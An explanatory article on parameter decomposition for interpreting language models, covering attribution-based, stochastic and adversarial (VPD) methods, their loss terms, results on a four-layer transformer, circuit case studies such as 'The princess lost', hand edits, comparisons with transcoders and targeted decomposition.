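An inspector looking for a reused subroutine in activations has to recognise it again on each new prompt, but the weights stay the same. If a network uses one subroutine to map landmarks to their cities in English, Italian and ten other contexts, the weights contain it only once. An inspector could in principle distinguish this from duplication, where the weights contain two copies in different layers.

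Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights into a sum of simple parts, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. This can work only if most of the weights make little difference on each input. Weights have no effect, for example, when they read from a direction in which the current activation has no component, or when they feed a neuron that then outputs zero. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that networks are modular in this sense, because otherwise there would be nothing to separate.

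Splitting the weights into parts also keeps the explanation close to the original network, because any combination of the parts is a possible setting of that network's weights. A transcoder instead imitates a layer with a wider network of a different kind, which may compute things the original layer could not.

### From attribution to adversarial search

Braun and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It looks for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible used for each input. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then keeps the k most important and trains them to reproduce the original network's output.

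In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) describe three problems with this method. Each component is as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would contain 280 billion numbers. Researchers must choose k in advance, although they rarely know how many mechanisms a network uses at once, and the method found the right components only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component entirely.

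The stochastic method replaces the large components with much smaller pieces of single weight matrices. It trains a second network to predict which pieces each input needs, instead of using gradients and a fixed k, and checks the predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces. It recovered the expected mechanisms in several toy models, including two on which the older method had failed. The result for one of the toy models, Braun and colleagues' network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs, is less reassuring than the others because Bhagat and colleagues have since questioned what that network computes.

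Random removal was too lenient a test for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a deliberate search could identify combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the output worse than random guessing. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore includes such a search in training. It also penalizes using one piece for two unrelated jobs.

### How VPD works

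VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which Bushnaq and colleagues call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming activation with one direction, V_c, and adds that multiple of another direction, U_c, to the output. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, storing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the whole matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for computation in superposition. Any part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't account for goes into a remainder, which the network should never need.

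The second network, the causal-importance function, gives every subcomponent a value g between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 1 means that the network needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it can do without it. To test these values, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, so the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent may stay, shrink or disappear. The output should be about the same for every choice of r.

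Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when a search picks the most damaging values of r | The network can do without the unneeded subcomponents even in bad combinations |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when r is random | The same for typical combinations; it also stops training from stalling early on |
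| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ, for a power p that falls during training | Each position needs few subcomponents |
| Frequency minimality | gᵖ × log₂(1 + the subcomponent's total gᵖ over the batch) | Each subcomponent does one job |
| Remainder penalty | The squared size of the remainder | The subcomponents add up to the original weights |

The frequency term, the least obvious of the terms, favors giving unrelated circuits separate subcomponents. Suppose one subcomponent serves two unrelated circuits, each at 1,000 positions in a batch. Importance minimality does not favor splitting it, because the total number of uses is 2,000 either way. But the frequency term is 2,000 × log₂ 2,001, or about 21,900, for the combined subcomponent and only about 19,900 for two separate ones.

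Whether a penalty on frequent use breaks up a reused subroutine depends on how the model represents the subroutine's inputs. Suppose the model represents the Colosseum along the same direction for English and Italian prompts, and VPD replaced the shared subcomponent with one copy for each language. On an English prompt, the Italian copy would count as unneeded, so r could leave it switched on, and the two copies together would write twice the correct amount. The reconstruction terms therefore keep the subcomponent whole. If the two languages used perpendicular directions, VPD could split the subcomponent without harm. An inspector would then have to notice that the two subcomponents write the same thing to recognise that the later step is shared.

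### Two parts that cancel

The reconstruction terms require that the network can lose any combination of unneeded subcomponents, which is much stricter than requiring that it can lose all of them at once. Suppose a model answers "Rome" because its score is 2 points higher than the score for "Paris". Part A raises the score for "Paris" by 5, and part B lowers it by 5. Removing both parts leaves the answer unchanged, but removing only part B puts "Paris" 3 points ahead.

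| Part A | Part B | Change in the score for "Paris" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0 | Rome |
| Removed | Removed | 0 | Rome |
| Present | Removed | +5 | Paris |
| Removed | Present | −5 | Rome |

An inspector who only tested removing both parts together would conclude that neither matters. If the inspector later deleted part B alone to change some other behaviour, the model would place the Colosseum in Paris. VPD has to count both parts as needed.

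The stricter rule also excludes explanations that merely memorise. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate component for every training text, each designed to produce the right output for that text alone. It would reproduce the network's behaviour on the training data without revealing how the network works. It would fail under the stricter rule because the components for other texts could be present in any combination and would interfere with the output.

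The rule also lets an inspector combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents accounts for one prompt and another set accounts for a second, the two sets together should still account for both. An inspector who identified a subroutine on one prompt could then rely on that finding on the next.

Random values of r would soon expose the cancellation if there were only two parts, but they might not if there were many. Suppose 500 unneeded parts each raise a score by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01. Random masks typically change the total by only about 0.1, because most of the effects cancel. An adversary that keeps the first 500 and removes the other 500 changes it by 5.

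However, the same calculation shows how an adversary could be too strict. In a network with circuits in superposition, inactive circuits add small amounts of noise that normally cancel, but an adversary could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want to count every such circuit as necessary. When evaluating a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same r for a subcomponent across a whole batch of texts, so that it cannot exploit noise specific to one text. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

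### Results on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on ordinary text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding and unembedding, into at most 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position.

They measured the model's loss on text with different subcomponents present. They also expressed each loss as the share of pretraining compute that had been used when the model first reached that loss in its original training run.

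| What is present | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed subcomponents and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Late in training, even a small improvement in loss takes a lot of compute, so the small gap between the losses is significant. The 205 subcomponents that an inspector would study at a typical position perform about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. This is still a respectable result for the field. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They caution that the comparison assumes both models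 used their training compute about equally efficiently.

The decomposition did much worse against an adversarial search for damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original model (zero if the two give identical probabilities) was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would score less than 11. Some combinations of these subcomponents are therefore essential to the model. Noise peculiar to single texts probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the search had to use one combination for all 128 texts in the batch. Bushnaq and colleagues think that a better decomposition could be substantially more robust.

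Most subcomponents were active on recognisable kinds of text, such as the word "it" or the first character of an emoticon. To compare them with transcoder features, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, then asked the model to find the odd one out. The model did about as well with subcomponents as with the features of ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. A few subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the activation pointed along V_c or against it.

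VPD can also find attention mechanisms that span several heads. In the model's second attention layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make most of the heads attend to recent tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention in every head that showed it, while ablating other query subcomponents made no visible difference. Someone studying one head at a time would have seen several separate mechanisms.

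### Whether the parts are stable

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders tend to split features as their dictionaries grow, which can hide reuse. VPD seems to avoid this. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (on a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972). The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary.

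They also matched the parts of small decompositions to those of larger ones. Of the features in a small transcoder, 57% had more than one match in a larger transcoder, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks. Different VPD runs do not resemble each other very closely, so some subcomponents may lack multiple matches simply because they have no close match at all.

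The experiments with different random starting points show this more directly. The table gives the average similarity between each part in one run and its closest match in another, where 1 means the two parts have identical directions.

| Parts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Directions VPD subcomponents read | 0.52 |
| Directions VPD subcomponents write | 0.48 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
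| Features of ordinary per-layer transcoders | 0.81 |
| Features of ordinary cross-layer transcoders | 0.61 |

Untrained subcomponents score only 0.13 for either direction and 0.01 as wholes, so the runs have something in common. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and they consider agreement between runs less important than faithfulness. But if two inspectors can get different lists of subroutines from the same weights, it is harder to say how many subroutines a network has or which tasks share them.

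### The princess and her crown

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues recalculated the importance of each one for this single word and kept those the model needed, even under adversarial removal. This left 150 subcomponents.

Two pathways contributed most. One carries the information that a princess is female from the token "princess" through the first MLP layer, and the last attention layer then moves it forward to "lost". Ablating the subcomponent that writes it there changed the model's top prediction to "his". The other pathway detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

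The researchers then repeated the search without the adversary and found only six subcomponents, all from the same two pathways. With just these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, and they also worked on "The lady lost". But when an adversary chose how much of the other subcomponents to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce "her", but they do not suppress the pathways that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same flaw, because researchers usually test them by removing everything else at once.

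Even the longer list is incomplete, since an adversary could still reduce the probability to 0.443. It is also a list of influences, so one cannot calculate the model's output from it. The researchers traced the main pathways and did not try to explain all 150 subcomponents.

The prompt "The prince lost" can be used to test whether the model reuses subcomponents across prompts. Its list has 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess prompt at the same positions. Both lists include the verb pathway, but the prince list lacks the subcomponents that carry femaleness. The corresponding subcomponents for "prince" are active in both male and female contexts, which suggests that the model predicts "his" unless something indicates a woman. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the shortest prince circuit, the model predicted "his".

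These two prompts are nearly the same task, so a large overlap is unsurprising. A stronger example comes from a prompt in which the model has to close an angled bracket. The last attention layer uses the same key subcomponent there as in the princess prompt, and although the tasks are unrelated, this subcomponent helps to fetch information from one or two tokens back in both. But the subcomponent is important on almost every token, so an inspector learns little about either task from it, as with the MLP blocks in Li and Subramani's circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try copying its activity from one task to the other.

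### An edit by hand

An inspector who understands what a subcomponent reads and writes should be able to change what it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes with a multiple of the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o", with fairly small effects on other text.

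They compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. When trained on ten examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The decomposition also helped LoRA, because the researchers used the emoticon subcomponent to find the training examples.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model has a few dedicated subcomponents. The edit shows that they understood this subcomponent well enough to predict the main effect of changing it, but not that editing by hand is better than ordinary training when examples are available.

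### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers with either VPD's subcomponents or transcoders and measured how much the loss rose. When they trained each method in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per layer or the total number of weights in the active parts.

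The comparison favours VPD because VPD learns to reproduce the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer separately. The researchers therefore trained transcoders on the final output too. They had to choose whether to give each transcoder the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD.

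| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

With matched training, VPD no longer has a general advantage. The best transcoders beat it under the conditions they trained for but do very badly under the other conditions. A transcoder that faithfully imitated its layer would work with either input, so these must have learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD gives similar results in both tests, so it is the safer choice for understanding how the original layers work, even though a transcoder can sometimes reproduce the output more accurately.

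### Decomposing a few behaviours at a time

Before VPD, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the stochastic method to a two-layer transformer with a known task. In each sequence, a special marker appeared twice, the second time at the end, and the model had to predict the token that had followed the first marker. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends back to that marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies it.

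The decomposition recovered both steps. It used a single subcomponent in every query, key and value matrix except the second layer's value matrix, where it used 11. That matrix has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. The output matched the original model's almost exactly, but the attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably, so even with a known circuit, matching the output did not guarantee that every intermediate step was right.

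Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP layer were specific to Bryant and one to Woods, and suppressing these made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport. With the Woods subcomponent suppressed, the model could still name him as the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed the fact in only one direction.

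Using so few sentences leaves most of each subcomponent unconstrained, because two sentences produce activations in only a few directions and the subcomponents can do anything in the others. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, solve this by also training on ordinary text. A catch-all component in each matrix handles whatever the target text does not need. This component is always present on ordinary text, but an adversary can remove it on the target text, so the subcomponents have to account for the target text on their own.

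After checking the method on toy models, the researchers applied it to the four-layer model using two lines of Python: "import numpy as", which programmers complete with "np", and "import pandas as", which they complete with "pd". Decomposing the model on both lines together produced 77 subcomponents. When the researchers decomposed it on each line separately, 18 of the 77 had a strong match only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas one, and 32 in both. The other eight had no strong match. Two runs with different starting points also agreed closely, especially on what the subcomponents read.

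They then used the same two lines on a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 Small. Ablating the subcomponents specific to one line erased its completion and barely changed the model's predictions on other text. In a more demanding test, they swapped the outputs of the numpy and pandas members in two pairs of subcomponents. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code. The subcomponents had not been trained for this swap, so its success is good evidence that they correspond to real steps in the model. When the researchers decomposed the model without ordinary text, every subcomponent had heavy side effects.

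A larger target was CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 1,638 subcomponents that handle CSS, using about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition of the four-layer model. A model consisting only of these subcomponents behaved much like the original on CSS, but it failed on every other language they tried, often repeating one word. Many of the subcomponents also handle other languages, so deleting all 1,638 would also impair the model on those languages. Others are surprisingly narrow. One is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, although the model could have used one subroutine for both.

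### Scale

The largest model completely decomposed in these studies has four layers. Decomposition is computationally demanding partly because the causal-importance function scores every subcomponent at every position. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the model it helps to explain. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that decomposing leading language models would require several orders of magnitude more scale, with no known answer to check the results against.

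Targeted decomposition takes less compute than full decomposition but finds only the mechanisms that the chosen text activates. An inspector worried about a rare behaviour would have to know which inputs trigger it. If two mechanisms can each produce an answer, the decomposition may also keep one and leave the backup in the catch-all, so an edit that seemed to remove the behaviour might not last. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that this problem is also unresolved for full decompositions.

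### Which description to shorten

VPD is designed to give a short description of the weights that the network needs on each input. The 205 subcomponents in use at a typical position contain at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the 28 million weights in the matrices that VPD split. The full set of 9,972 subcomponents may not be shorter than the network, though, because it contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices the subcomponents belong to. The main benefit to an inspector is that each input involves only a small part of the total.

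Description length also gives a reason for the frequency penalty. An error in a subcomponent does more harm if the network uses that subcomponent often, so frequently used subcomponents have to be stored more precisely. Bushnaq and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of extra bits this takes grows with the logarithm of how often the network uses the subcomponent.

But even when the list of weights is short, a description of what they compute may be long. Suppose one subcomponent feeds a neuron when the text is about a landmark, and another feeds the same neuron when the text is about Italy. If the neuron is active only when both are true, neither subcomponent's label will include that condition, even if both labels are simple and accurate. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the description they shorten is a proxy for the one they want, which would also cover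 the nonlinear steps. Preliminary measurements suggest that VPD's subcomponents interact more simply than they might have, but nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

### From subcomponents to subroutines

A subcomponent belongs to a single matrix and reads only one direction, while a subroutine may span several layers. To recover whole subroutines, researchers have to group subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues do this by minimising another description length:

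Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions that need group i, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The first part is the description length needed to name the group each time the network uses it, and the second is the length needed to describe its contents. The researchers choose α to balance the two.

Suppose there are 10,000 groups, α is 10, and two subcomponents are each needed at 100 positions. If they are kept separate, their description length is 200 × (13.3 + 10), or about 4,700. If they are needed together at 90 of those positions, a merged group is used at 110 positions and its description length is 110 × (13.3 + 20), or about 3,700, so merging is better. If they are needed together at only ten positions, the merged description length is about 6,300, so keeping them separate is better. With this α, merging shortens the description when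 the two coincide at more than about 60 of their 100 positions.

In principle, this rule suits reuse. The parts of a shared subroutine are always needed together, so they should merge. A subroutine that serves ten tasks equally is needed alongside the parts specific to any one task only a tenth of the time, so it should stay separate from them. In practice, the boundaries between subroutines depend on α, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. They rarely used the groups in their own analysis because the individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret.

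The grouping method also counts subcomponents as coinciding only when the network needs them at the same token position. Attention works across positions, so in Christensen and Smith's task the network may need a query subcomponent at the final marker and the matching key subcomponent several tokens earlier. The method would never count these two as coinciding, even though they belong to one subroutine.
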